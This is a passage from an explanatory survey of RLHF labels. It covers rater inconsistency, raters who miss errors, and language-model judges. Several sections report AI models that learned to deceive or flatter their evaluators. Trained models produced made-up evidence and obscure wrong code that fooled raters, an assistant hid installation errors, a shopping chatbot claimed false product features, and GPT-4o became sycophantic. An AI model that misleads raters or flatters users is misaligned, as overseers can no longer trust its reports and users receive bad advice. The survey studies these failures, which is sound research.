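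The choice of method also affected which reward model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and one on its rankings. They used each to pick the best of 64 answers from Alpaca-7B, a small language model, and had people judge the chosen answers against those of an older OpenAI model.

| How people judged the answers | Gain in win rate, reward model trained on ratings | Gain in win rate, reward model trained on rankings |
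|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 5.3 points | 11.2 points |
| Rating | 5 points | 4.3 points |

The gains are relative to picking one of Alpaca's answers at random. The reward model trained on rankings had a clear advantage when people ranked the answers, but not when they rated them. A developer who used rankings for both training and testing would have seen only the larger gain.

Developers also discard some of what raters tell them. Anthropic's interface recorded how strongly a worker preferred a reply, but its researchers dropped the weakest preferences and treated all the others as equal. In *CHEEMS*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) built a Chinese reward-model benchmark by having different people compare overlapping sets of three answers to the same prompt. Sometimes the choices formed a loop, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. An algorithm then merged the answers in the loop and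 left them unranked. The resulting ranking is consistent, but it does not show whether somebody made a mistake or the raters applied different standards.

### Whether an answer expresses a preference

The political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that when people answered the same political question months apart, their two answers often had little to do with each other. Many seemed to have no opinion and to have answered only because somebody asked. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some RLHF labels are of this kind, and that developers should check for them before deciding how to combine labels. They distinguish four kinds of response:

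| Kind of response | Explanation | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference but has to answer | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
| Measurement artefact | The rater misreads the answer or misunderstands the task | Fix the task or screen raters |
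| Genuine preference | The rater has a real view, though perhaps not a settled one | Use it for training |

Some of the mismatch between ratings and rankings may arise because people construct their preferences as they answer. Psychologists showed in 1971 that people can choose A over B and still give B the higher score, because choosing and scoring draw attention to different features.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the four kinds in PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot replies on a 100-point scale. They found 44 cases in which one person had scored the same reply, by the same model to the same prompt, at least 15 points apart on different occasions. They classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

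In the clearest example of a non-attitude, a user wrote "Hello" and the chatbot offered to help. One person scored this exchange 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. An example of a constructed preference was a neutral reply about whether the musician Kanye West is a good role model, which the same person scored 87 and 54 on different occasions. The reply could seem balanced or evasive, and the researchers suppose that the rater had a different impression each time. In one example of an artefact, the chatbot merely repeated the user's words, and a rater scored the reply 1 on one occasion and 47 on another. In the example of a genuine preference, a reply that agreed with a political opinion received scores of 63 and 85.

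These labels are the researchers' interpretations. A careless rater could also have given the greeting 10, 50 and 100. The researchers considered the type of content when classifying each case, which partly explains why they classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes. They also selected the 44 cases for being inconsistent, so the proportions do not show how common each kind is in PRISM as a whole. The overall rate of inconsistency also depends on which pairs are counted. The paper's main figure is 19.9 per cent of 683 pairs of near-identical exchanges, but an appendix gives 54.9 per cent of 43,933 pairs.

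### Harm ratings and majority verdicts

The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains scores from 0 to 100 for how harmful a prompt is. It has no repeated prompts, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar ones scored by the same person. They found seven pairs, with scores from 100 people, and judged three of the pairs to be the same request in different words. For those three, a person's two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 per cent of 281 cases. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown.

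In the other four pairs, one prompt was meant to be worse than the other. In 7.9 per cent of those cases, raters scored the supposedly milder prompt at least 15 points higher. One person gave 100 to a story about children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent and which were worse, and some readers might disagree with those decisions. For example, raising a reactor's power could sound less malicious than overriding its controls.

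Ghafouri and colleagues then examined whether inconsistent raters affect majority verdicts. They grouped prompts into themes, such as self-harm and privacy, and measured how much each person's scores varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation in random groups of the same person's scores. A low ratio means the person scored prompts on the same theme similarly, and a ratio near 1 means their scores varied as much within a theme as across themes.

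People with ratios below the median gave harm scores 13.2 points higher, on average, than people above it. The researchers then simulated small labelling projects with five raters per prompt, labelling a prompt "harmful" when most of its scores were over 50. When they removed the people above the median, 18.6 per cent of verdicts flipped. The appendix reports that 17 prompts flipped when only the more consistent half voted and 11 when only the less consistent half did. It gives no figure for removing a random half, which would also change some close verdicts.

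The ratio is an imperfect measure of whether a rater has a real preference, because prompts on the same theme can differ in how harmful they are. A question about self-injury from somebody trying to avoid the risks is less worrying than a similar question with no reason given. A rater who distinguishes between them will have a higher ratio than one who scores everything about self-injury near 100, and the second rater will also have a higher average score. This could explain part of the link between consistency and strictness, and filtering by the ratio could remove careful raters. The 18.6 per cent figure shows that verdicts depend on whose scores count, but not that the scores left after filtering are more valid. The researchers did not train a model on the filtered labels, and say it is an open question whether filtering would improve a reward model.

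### Inattention, averaging and cost

Inattention is unlikely to explain all of the inconsistency, though it may explain many individual cases. Ghafouri and colleagues' category of artefacts includes replies that a rater apparently did not read. But they found that inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks, and that it varied with the content and wording of prompts. Rater characteristics such as age, education and politics explained almost none of it, so developers could not avoid the problem by recruiting a different group.

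Errors cancel out across many raters in some cases but not in others, as the pairs of equivalent prompts show. For the two prompts about finding weaknesses in an app, 22.2 per cent of raters gave scores more than 30 points apart, but the averages were 48.2 and 49.3, so the differences almost entirely cancelled out. For the reactor prompts, a similar share of raters (24.2 per cent) gave scores that far apart, but the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. More raters would have made those averages more precise without closing the 15-point gap.

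Developers could also use a more elaborate formula, with separate terms for individual raters and prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that this might fit the inconsistencies, but say their categories would still be needed. A score with no preference behind it should not influence training, but a score that holds only under one wording still contains some information, and fitting both as noise hides this difference.

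The third objection is cost. The cheapest check repeats 5 to 8 per cent of the items each person labels, with at least 20 other items in between so that people are less likely to remember their first answer. In Ghafouri and colleagues' example, a project with 10,000 labels at 50 cents each would need 500 more, adding $250 to a budget of $5,000. Adding reworded versions raises the cost by 15 to 25 per cent, and a full study with interviews and repeat sessions adds at least 50 per cent. The researchers do not know how much checking is enough to improve the data.

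Ghafouri and colleagues accept that the problem may fade as developers make more use of verifiable rewards, but note that safety training and evaluation still rely on human judgements. In the November 2026 edition of the textbook, Lambert still lists training on preferences as one of the three main ways to turn a raw language model into a useful one.

### A consistent rater with a different question in mind

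A rater who always gives "helpful" the same unintended meaning can pass all four consistency checks that Ghafouri and colleagues describe. Developers can repeat an item later, reword it, reverse the order of the answers, or use different items that involve the same value. Suppose a rater thinks "helpful" means reassuring. They pick the long, kind answer about heartburn every time the question comes up, even when that answer appears second or the question asks which answer assists the user more effectively. They also choose the kinder answer to a question about back pain.

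Each check compares the rater's answers only with their other answers. If developers gave consistent raters more weight, this rater would have more influence than someone who noticed the ibuprofen one time and missed it another.

To find such a difference, developers have to compare raters with one another. Test designers use a method called differential item functioning, which looks for items that two groups answer differently even though their other results are similar. For example, two groups of raters might agree on most pairs of answers but differ whenever the kinder answer contains less information. They may be reading "helpful" differently, or they may understand it the same way but disagree about how much kindness matters. Developers should rewrite the question in the first case, but in the second they might train the model to suit different users. The labels look the same either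 way, so Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing 10 to 20 raters about how they interpret the criteria. They also suggest replacing a broad word such as "helpful" with specific questions about accuracy, completeness and clarity.

Comparing raters can reveal how they interpret a criterion only if their interpretations differ. If every rater takes "helpful" to mean "reassuring", developers would have to ask the raters what they meant or compare the labels with outside evidence.

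## What raters can see, and when they judge

A rater can understand "helpful" exactly as the developers do, apply it sincerely, and still produce labels for a different quality. In the heartburn case, a rater who cares only about the patient's health may pick the long, kind answer because they do not know that ibuprofen can damage the stomach. The label then records which answer seemed better for the patient's health to someone without that knowledge, so the applied criterion is apparent benefit rather than the intended target, actual benefit.

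Sometimes the rater cannot see a quality that a doctor could. In other cases the quality depends on what happens later, and even a doctor cannot observe on the day of the conversation whether the man's stomach will heal. Developers can address the first problem by giving raters more expertise, time or information. They can address the second only by waiting for the later effects or predicting them.

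### How often raters must notice an error

Suppose a correct but cautious answer competes with a wrong but confident one. The rater spots the error with probability d, and then always picks the correct answer. A rater who misses the error thinks both answers are right and chooses by style, picking the cautious one only 30 per cent of the time. The correct answer's chance of winning is

P(correct answer wins) = d + 0.3 × (1 − d) = 0.3 + 0.7d

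This is above one half only if d is greater than 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. The Bradley-Terry formula turns each chance of winning into a difference in reward.

| Chance of spotting the error (d) | Correct answer wins | Correct answer's lead in reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 37% | −0.53 |
| 0.2 | 44% | −0.24 |
| 0.5 | 65% | 0.62 |
| 0.9 | 93% | 2.59 |

Every rater in this example wants the correct answer to win. But if they spot only one error in ten, the reward model learns to score the wrong answer higher. More labels from equally skilled raters make that outcome more certain.

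The threshold depends on how much raters like confidence. If those who miss the error pick the cautious answer 40 per cent of the time, d must exceed 0.17. If they pick it 10 per cent of the time, d must exceed 0.44. The chance of spotting an error also varies by subject, so one set of labels could reward correctness on easy questions and confidence on hard ones.

### Assertive answers and missed errors

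In an early experiment on this problem, *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) collected 900 texts, mostly written by language models, including news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One group of crowdworkers checked each text for ten kinds of error, such as factual mistakes, repetition and refusing a reasonable request. Another group scored its overall quality from 1 to 5 by whatever standard they thought important.

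The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the user's request lowered it much less. Raters may not have cared much about these errors, or may not have noticed them. The second explanation is plausible because a refusal is obvious, whereas a false statement has to be checked. Even the crowdworkers whose job was to find errors agreed less about factual mistakes (0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) than about refusals (0.94).

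Crowdworkers' overall impressions of a text also affected whether they marked errors in it. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed them texts that a model had written for a different prompt. These texts were irrelevant to the prompt shown but no more likely to be false, yet crowdworkers marked them as factually wrong more often.

In a second experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to write either cautiously or authoritatively. Crowdworkers again looked for errors, and the researchers checked a sample of 300 texts themselves. The table leaves out refusals.

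| Style | Texts with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers | Crowdworkers' rate as a share of the researchers' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| Default | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

The researchers found the most errors in the assertive texts, where the crowdworkers found the fewest. If the researchers were right, and crowdworkers flagged only real errors, the last column is a rough estimate of d. It falls below 0.29 for the default and assertive texts, even though the crowdworkers had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. But the sample had only about 60 texts for each of the five writing styles, so each of the researchers' error rates is based on about 15 errors or fewer. The researchers also knew what they were testing, and they acknowledge that their ratings were not strictly unbiased.

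Assertiveness and overall quality scores correlated at 0.68. Hosking and colleagues point out that this does not show which causes which, since good answers may also sound more assertive. The error counts are better evidence of contamination because they compare crowdworkers' judgements with a separate check.

Crowdworkers who looked for specific errors before giving an overall score took those errors into account more. Asking raters to check facts first might therefore bring their labels closer to the intended target, although this will not help with errors they cannot find.

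### Length, citations and agreement

Long answers can have a similar effect. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, whether or not they were correct. When the model explained a wrong answer, only 17.2 per cent of participants' own answers were correct.

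On websites where people vote between two answers, longer answers tend to win more votes. *SciArena* (2025), which collects votes on answers based on scientific literature, reports a length coefficient of 0.141, compared with 0.25 for Chatbot Arena and 0.33 for Search Arena, a similar site for models that search the web. A higher coefficient means a stronger association between length and votes. These figures do not show how much of the effect is contamination, because a longer answer may contain more useful information.

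Citations are a clearer case, because researchers can check whether the source supports the claim. *Search Arena* (2025) estimated a coefficient of 0.29 for citations that supported the claim and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. Voters rewarded the presence of citations, probably because checking one means opening and reading the source.

Voters on scientific questions seem to be more careful. They preferred correctly attributed citations in *SciArena*, and *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that people favoured more diverse citations but fewer in total. They also penalised answers whose citations did not match the reference list, a fault visible without opening any source. But the difference in length between two answers had an estimated effect of 21.4 per cent on the win rate in one of that study's datasets,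 while differences in content, as the study measured them, had no significant effect.

To separate style from content, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature (length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user or vagueness) while keeping the rest as similar as possible. People compared 100 pairs for each feature. On average, they slightly preferred answers with less of the exaggerated feature (the correlation between their choices and the feature was −0.12).

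In the labels used to train reward models, by contrast, raters had chosen the answer with list formatting 65.5 per cent of the time when only one of the two had it, and the answer with jargon 54.4 per cent of the time when only one contained it. Structured answers may often be better in other ways too, but a reward model trained on these labels can still learn to reward the structure itself. In the rewritten pairs, the reward model's choices correlated positively with the exaggerated features (0.36). Correcting for this can go too far. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that some reward models trained to avoid a length bias preferred short wrong answers to correct ones.

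The evidence is mixed on whether people prefer sycophantic answers, which flatter users or agree with them too readily. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that people chose the more flattering answer only about half the time, while language models acting as judges chose it 75 to 85 per cent of the time. But in two experiments with 1,604 people, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that participants rated sycophantic answers as higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic model more, and were more willing to use it again.

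One possible reason for the difference is whose opinion the model agreed with. Bharadwaj and colleagues used invented opinions, such as the view that modern art is lazy. In one of the sycophancy experiments, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives. If raters find agreement more appealing when it concerns them personally, paid raters judging other people's conversations may be less swayed by it than users judging their own.

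### Training on judgements that miss errors

A policy trained on such labels might learn to make its errors harder to notice. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on two tasks with known correct answers. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote programs.

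For the reading task, the researchers used a general reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes and a task-specific one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for the problem, because raters in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests of their own.

People then judged outputs the models had produced before and after training, without knowing which was which. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgements.

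| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely improved correctness. The reading model's arguments for wrong answers became more consistent, and its made-up evidence, including statistics, became more convincing. Wrong programs became harder to read and could pass every test a rater wrote. Raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's, so they had not become lazier.

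These results are weaker evidence about ordinary RLHF than they first appear. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models in the reading task never received the passage. The models scored each argument using only the question, the two possible answers and the argument itself, so they could reward a plausible argument without being able to check it against the passage. The policy received only the first few hundred tokens of each passage, which in about 86 to 88 per cent of cases was too little to determine the correct answer.

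Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model but supplied the full passages. They also used a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50. When they kept the other changes but withheld the full passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the passage accounts for most of the gain. They did not repeat the human study or the training with the task-specific reward model.

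*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from the original researchers. They say they withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who have too little time to check a long text, and that cutting off long inputs is common in practice. This is a reasonable way to study judges who cannot check an answer. But a person with three minutes can still look up part of the passage. These reward models had no access to it, so their d, in terms of the earlier example, was close to zero.

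The programming result is less doubtful, although it has similar problems. About 30 per cent of problem descriptions lost their endings because they exceeded the model's input limit, and a limit on output length may have encouraged dense code. The critics would be somewhat surprised if these problems explained most of the effect. They accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, and dispute only how far this experiment shows models doing so under normal conditions.

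### When raters see only part of what happened

Raters can miss things even when they read everything in front of them, because a chatbot may search websites or run commands that they never see. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem mathematically. It differs from the problem of hidden context described by Siththaranjan and colleagues, in which the reward model lacks information about the rater.

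Let G be the true value of everything that happened. The rater sees only part of what happened, forms beliefs about the rest and uses both to estimate G. This estimate is G_obs. The theory assumes that raters choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula, with G_obs in place of G. Reinforcement learning then favours the policy with the highest average G_obs, the policy that looks best to the rater.

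In one of the paper's examples, an assistant installs software and a rater reads a log of the results. The assistant can run the installation normally or with a setting that hides error messages. The values below are illustrative and assume that a rater who sees an empty log thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the assistant hid a failure and a 90 per cent chance that it never tried.

| What happened | What the log shows | True value (G) | Rater's estimate (G_obs) |
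|---|---|---|---|
| Installation succeeded | Success message | 6 | 6 |
| Installation failed, error visible | Error message | −5 | −5 |
| Installation failed, error hidden | Nothing | −6 | −0.6 |
| Assistant did not try | Nothing | 0 | −0.6 |

If half of all installations succeed, running them normally has an average true value of 0.5, and the rater estimates the same value. Hiding errors has a true value of 0, but the rater estimates it at 2.7, so the policy learns to hide them. With these numbers, hiding errors gets more reward unless the rater thinks an empty log is more than 83 per cent likely to mean a hidden failure.

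Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. They measure overestimation as max(0, G_obs − G) and underestimation as max(0, G − G_obs). A policy shows deceptive inflation if, compared with the truly best policy, it produces more overestimation on average and looks better to the rater. The definition does not require the policy to intend to deceive anyone.

The opposite problem is overjustification, in which a policy reduces underestimation in a way that makes its work worse. Suppose the log is normally empty after a successful installation, and a suspicious rater assumes the assistant did nothing. The assistant can then gain reward by printing a long log that proves it did the work, even though the user would rather not read it. The paper compares this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

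Lang and colleagues prove that a policy that looks best but is not truly best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, provided that the truly best policy does not look equally good. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater. The result also applies to direct preference optimisation.

The problem would disappear if raters knew exactly how the policy behaves and reasoned perfectly about it, because they would mark down an empty log based on how often one meant a hidden failure. Real raters don't have this knowledge, but developers could try to include the raters' beliefs in the formula that turns choices into rewards. In four small simulations, ordinary RLHF never produced the best policy, while a method given the rater's beliefs produced it three times. The researchers attribute one of those successes to luck.

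Knowing raters' beliefs is not always enough. In the installation example, a success message looks the same whether or not the assistant turned on the setting that hides errors. The rater's choices therefore reveal only an average of how good or bad the two kinds of success are, not the value of each. Developers would need to show raters more of what happened, at least for some of the labels. Lang and colleagues also suggest letting raters question the policy about what they cannot see, but this works only if the policy answers truthfully.

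### The GPT-4o update

User feedback is also limited because people usually give it before they have seen the results of following the advice. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

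The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it says user feedback can also favour agreeable answers, and that this probably contributed to the change.

The ratings were one of several possible causes. OpenAI had combined several changes, including ones to the model's memory of users and to how recent its data was. Each had seemed beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have contributed to the sycophancy, and that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting it. It found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a general effect. The episode is consistent with thumbs-up ratings rewarding sycophancy, but it does not show how much of the increase they caused.

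OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, which gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their responses, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly wrong, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

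The A/B tests relied on thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. They were useful for learning whether users liked the update, but a model that gains approval by agreeing with people should also score well on tests that measure the same kind of approval.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had decided the behaviour was unacceptable, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. Users who rate a response later can take any regret into account, but they may still be satisfied with advice that didn't benefit them, for example if they never learn it was bad.

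Later evidence from another chatbot also links immediate approval with possible harm. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the model might disempower users in ways they would regret. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for this received thumbs-up ratings more often than average. The paper suggests that this may reveal a weakness of training on short-term preferences, but notes that some people may have a lasting wish to let an AI decide for them, in which case collecting ratings later would not remove the pattern.

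### Judging after simulated consequences

Developers could wait to collect ratings until users have seen the results of the advice, but this is slow and may expose people to harm. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose simulating the results instead. After a user makes a decision, a language model acting as a world model predicts what happens next, and a rater sees that prediction before judging the conversation.

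When people rate advice immediately, they have to imagine how it will turn out, so the policy can raise its score by making them too optimistic. Simulated hindsight aims to remove this incentive by taking the outcome from a world model that is not given the policy's sales talk. The policy therefore cannot improve the predicted outcome of a purchase by exaggerating how good the product is.

In the main experiment, a shopping chatbot could see the features and prices of three products, while the user had to ask about them. The true utility was 0 if the user bought nothing and −1 if they bought a product that lacked a required feature. Otherwise, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price the user paid. For example, if someone paid $1,000 for a suitable television when another suitable one cost $800, the true utility was 0.8.

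Llama 3.1 70B, another Meta model, served as both the customer who gave feedback and the world model, so the training used no human ratings. When smaller models trained on immediate feedback, simulated satisfaction rose steadily while true utility fell below zero. In one example, a customer needed a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot trained with hindsight correctly said that none of the products had it, but the one trained on immediate feedback said that two did.

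The researchers then tested two trained chatbots with 200 people. Each person had a shopping requirement, talked to one of the chatbots, decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated hindsight |
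|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from buyers' returns | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The immediate ratings were almost equal, so a developer who looked only at those would have missed the difference. Immediate ratings correlated significantly with true utility only among people who used the second chatbot, which suggests that an early rating can be informative if the chatbot has not learned to inflate expectations.

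Training on hindsight feedback also helped outside shopping. On tests for false or invented statements, where higher scores are better, the model trained this way averaged 0.50, compared with 0.44 for the original model and 0.43 for the one trained on immediate feedback.

Liang and colleagues argue that the method can work even when the world model makes mistakes, because the policy has no incentive to distort its predictions. But those mistakes still affect the reward. If the world model consistently overrates a product, the policy can learn to recommend it without misleading anyone about the product.

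The shopping task was also unusually easy to simulate, because each product either had the required feature or did not, and the experiment included a table showing which did. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not capture cause and effect in longer, more complicated situations. For the heartburn question, the world model would have to predict whether the man keeps taking ibuprofen, whether his stomach gets worse and whether he recognises the signs of bleeding in time. If it predicts that smaller meals and an antacid will cure him, a rater judging in hindsight will still prefer the long, kind answer.

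## Model judges working from written criteria

A language model can replace a human rater. Developers write a criterion into a prompt, add a user's request and one or more answers, and ask the model to judge the answers. They can use its verdicts as labels for training a reward model, as they would a person's choices, or use its scores directly as rewards in reinforcement learning. Both methods are forms of AI feedback. Anyone with the prompt can read exactly what the developers asked for, but the model still has to interpret the words and weigh one requirement against another, so the criterion it applies can differ from the written one, as it can with human raters.

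### From a principle to a label

The approach dates from constitutional AI, which Anthropic used to train a model to be harmless without human labels for harm. Bai and colleagues first had an assistant criticise and rewrite its own answers to harmful requests, then trained a new model on the rewrites. That model wrote two answers to each of 182,831 harmful prompts. A separate feedback model received the conversation, a written principle and the two answers as options A and B. One principle was to choose the less harmful answer, favouring what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The researchers wrote 16 principles and drew one at random for each comparison.

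The researchers used the probability that the feedback model gave to each option as the label. If it gave A a probability of 0.8, the reward model's loss is lowest when A scores ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, above B. When the feedback model reasoned in writing before answering, it usually gave one option a probability close to 1. Policies trained on those labels gave more extreme answers, so the researchers restricted the probabilities to between 40 and 60 per cent. That limits the lead for any one pair to ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. The reward therefore depended on a numerical setting that is not in the principles.

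Policies trained for too long became harsh or added stock reassurance. One answered a question about racial superiority by rejecting the idea and then telling the user they were valued exactly as they were. The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory and overreactive answers, and the behaviour seemed to improve, although they judged this only by reading samples. With human raters, the same change would have required new instructions and new labels.

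### General and specific principles

Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, tested how detailed the principles need to be. They trained one reward model on labels from four principles for each of five traits, such as a stated desire for power or self-preservation. They trained another on labels from principles whose only criterion was which answer was best for humanity. They then gave both models multiple-choice questions in which one option expressed an unwanted trait.

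The general principle worked almost as well as the specific ones on these questions. It also produced a reward model that detected ordinary harmful content better than one trained on human labels. Crowdworkers found a policy trained with the general principle almost as helpful and harmless as one trained with the more explicit constitution. The specific principles still gave developers finer control over particular harms.

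A vague phrase like "best for humanity" can work only because the feedback model has already learned some meaning for it from its training text. Kundu and colleagues count this as a drawback, since a short constitution leaves important moral questions to a model whose workings are opaque. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) adds that the model may favour perspectives that are common in its training data, and that developers may struggle to notice this before release. In the heartburn case, "best for humanity" leaves open whether a blunt warning is better than a calm answer. The criterion "Prefer the answer that identifies a medicine which could be causing the symptom" would decide between them, but it is deficient because it ignores whether the answer mentions signs of bleeding.

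Longer documents also leave room for interpretation. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) had three models judge 5,000 answers against OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1 per cent of the answers as problematic, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5 per cent and OpenAI's o3 35.5 per cent. Their agreement was moderate (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers found that most disagreements came from different readings of the principles, not from oversights. For example, the judges could differ over whether deliberately leaving out some information breaks a rule about being factual.

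Some of this is because some judges are stricter than others, whichever standard they apply. In *SpecEval* (2025), Gemini 2.0 Flash was the most lenient judge and GPT-4.1 tended to be the strictest, whether the written standard came from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

### Five criteria, one verdict

When a prompt lists several criteria, the judge also has to decide how much each one matters. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, studied this with Arena-Hard-Auto, in which a model judge compares a chatbot's answers to 500 questions with those of an older GPT-4 model. They asked the judge for an overall verdict and one on each of five criteria, without saying how to weight the criteria. They calculated how closely the chatbots' scores on each criterion followed their overall scores.

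| Criterion | Correlation with overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

These are averages for four judges: GPT-3.5 Turbo (November 2023 version), GPT-4o mini (July 2024), GPT-4o (August 2024) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024). The paper calls the pattern implicit reweighting because the judges weighted the criteria very unequally without being told to.

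The correlations alone do not prove that style decided the verdicts. They compare whole chatbots, and a chatbot that writes well may also be right more often. A judge might also form an overall impression first and then give a matching mark for style.

In a second, more direct experiment, the researchers altered the top-scoring chatbot's answers and had GPT-4o mini judge them again. Changing one important fact in each answer reduced the chatbot's score by 13 per cent, while a sarcastic tone reduced it by 96 per cent. Compressing the answers reduced it by 63 per cent, even though conciseness was one of the five stated criteria and the compressing model had instructions to keep every factual claim. The changes differed in size, since one altered a single fact and the others altered the whole text, and compression may have removed something useful. Still, a policy trained on these scores could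 lose much more reward for a sarcastic tone than for an important factual error.

### Schematic adherence

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, measured how well a judge's verdicts on the separate criteria account for its overall verdicts. They call this schematic adherence. For each comparison i, the judge gives five scores, f₁ to f₅, and an overall score, o. The researchers fit the regression

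o_i = β₀ + β₁f_i1 + β₂f_i2 + β₃f_i3 + β₄f_i4 + β₅f_i5 + ε_i

Each β is the weight the judge appears to give a criterion, and ε is the part of the overall score that the formula fails to predict. Schematic adherence is the share of variation in overall scores that the regression explains:

R² = 1 − Σ(o_i − ô_i)² / Σ(o_i − ō)²

Here ô is the predicted score and ō is the average score. The researchers also fit a version with squares and products of the criterion scores, in case the judges combined them nonlinearly, and reported the higher of the two R² values.

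| Judge | Schematic adherence |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini (July 2024) | 0.74 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (January 2024) | 0.55 |
| QwQ-32B (2025), with reasoning | 0.48 |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 0.39–0.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B (2025), with reasoning | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 0.10–0.13 |

All four are old models by now, so the range says little about current judges.

Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, attribute the unexplained share to factors outside the written criteria. That reading is too strong, because some of the share may be random variation and some may come from judges following their instructions. The prompt told judges to consider how much each criterion mattered for the given subject. A judge that gave safety more weight for a medical question than for a programming question would be following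 the prompt, but a regression with one fixed set of weights would count the difference as unexplained.

High adherence is not evidence of validity either. Suppose a judge favours the long, kind answer about heartburn and so marks it higher on all five criteria and overall. If it does this in every comparison, its adherence will be perfect even though it missed the ibuprofen. The 2025 study found signs of this. Rankings on most pairs of criteria correlated above 0.93, so marks for correctness, completeness and style were nearly interchangeable, which Feuer and colleagues call factor collapse. Conciseness was more distinct, partly because it had little influence on the overall verdict. Asking about each criterion separately changed the scores considerably but not the chatbots' order, which suggests that asking for all the marks at once does not cause the collapse.

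Part of the overlap may be real, because a more capable chatbot tends to write answers that are both more correct and more complete. Real overlap is hard to distinguish from the effect of the judge's general impression using ordinary answers, but easier using answers that are correct but rude, or polished but wrong.

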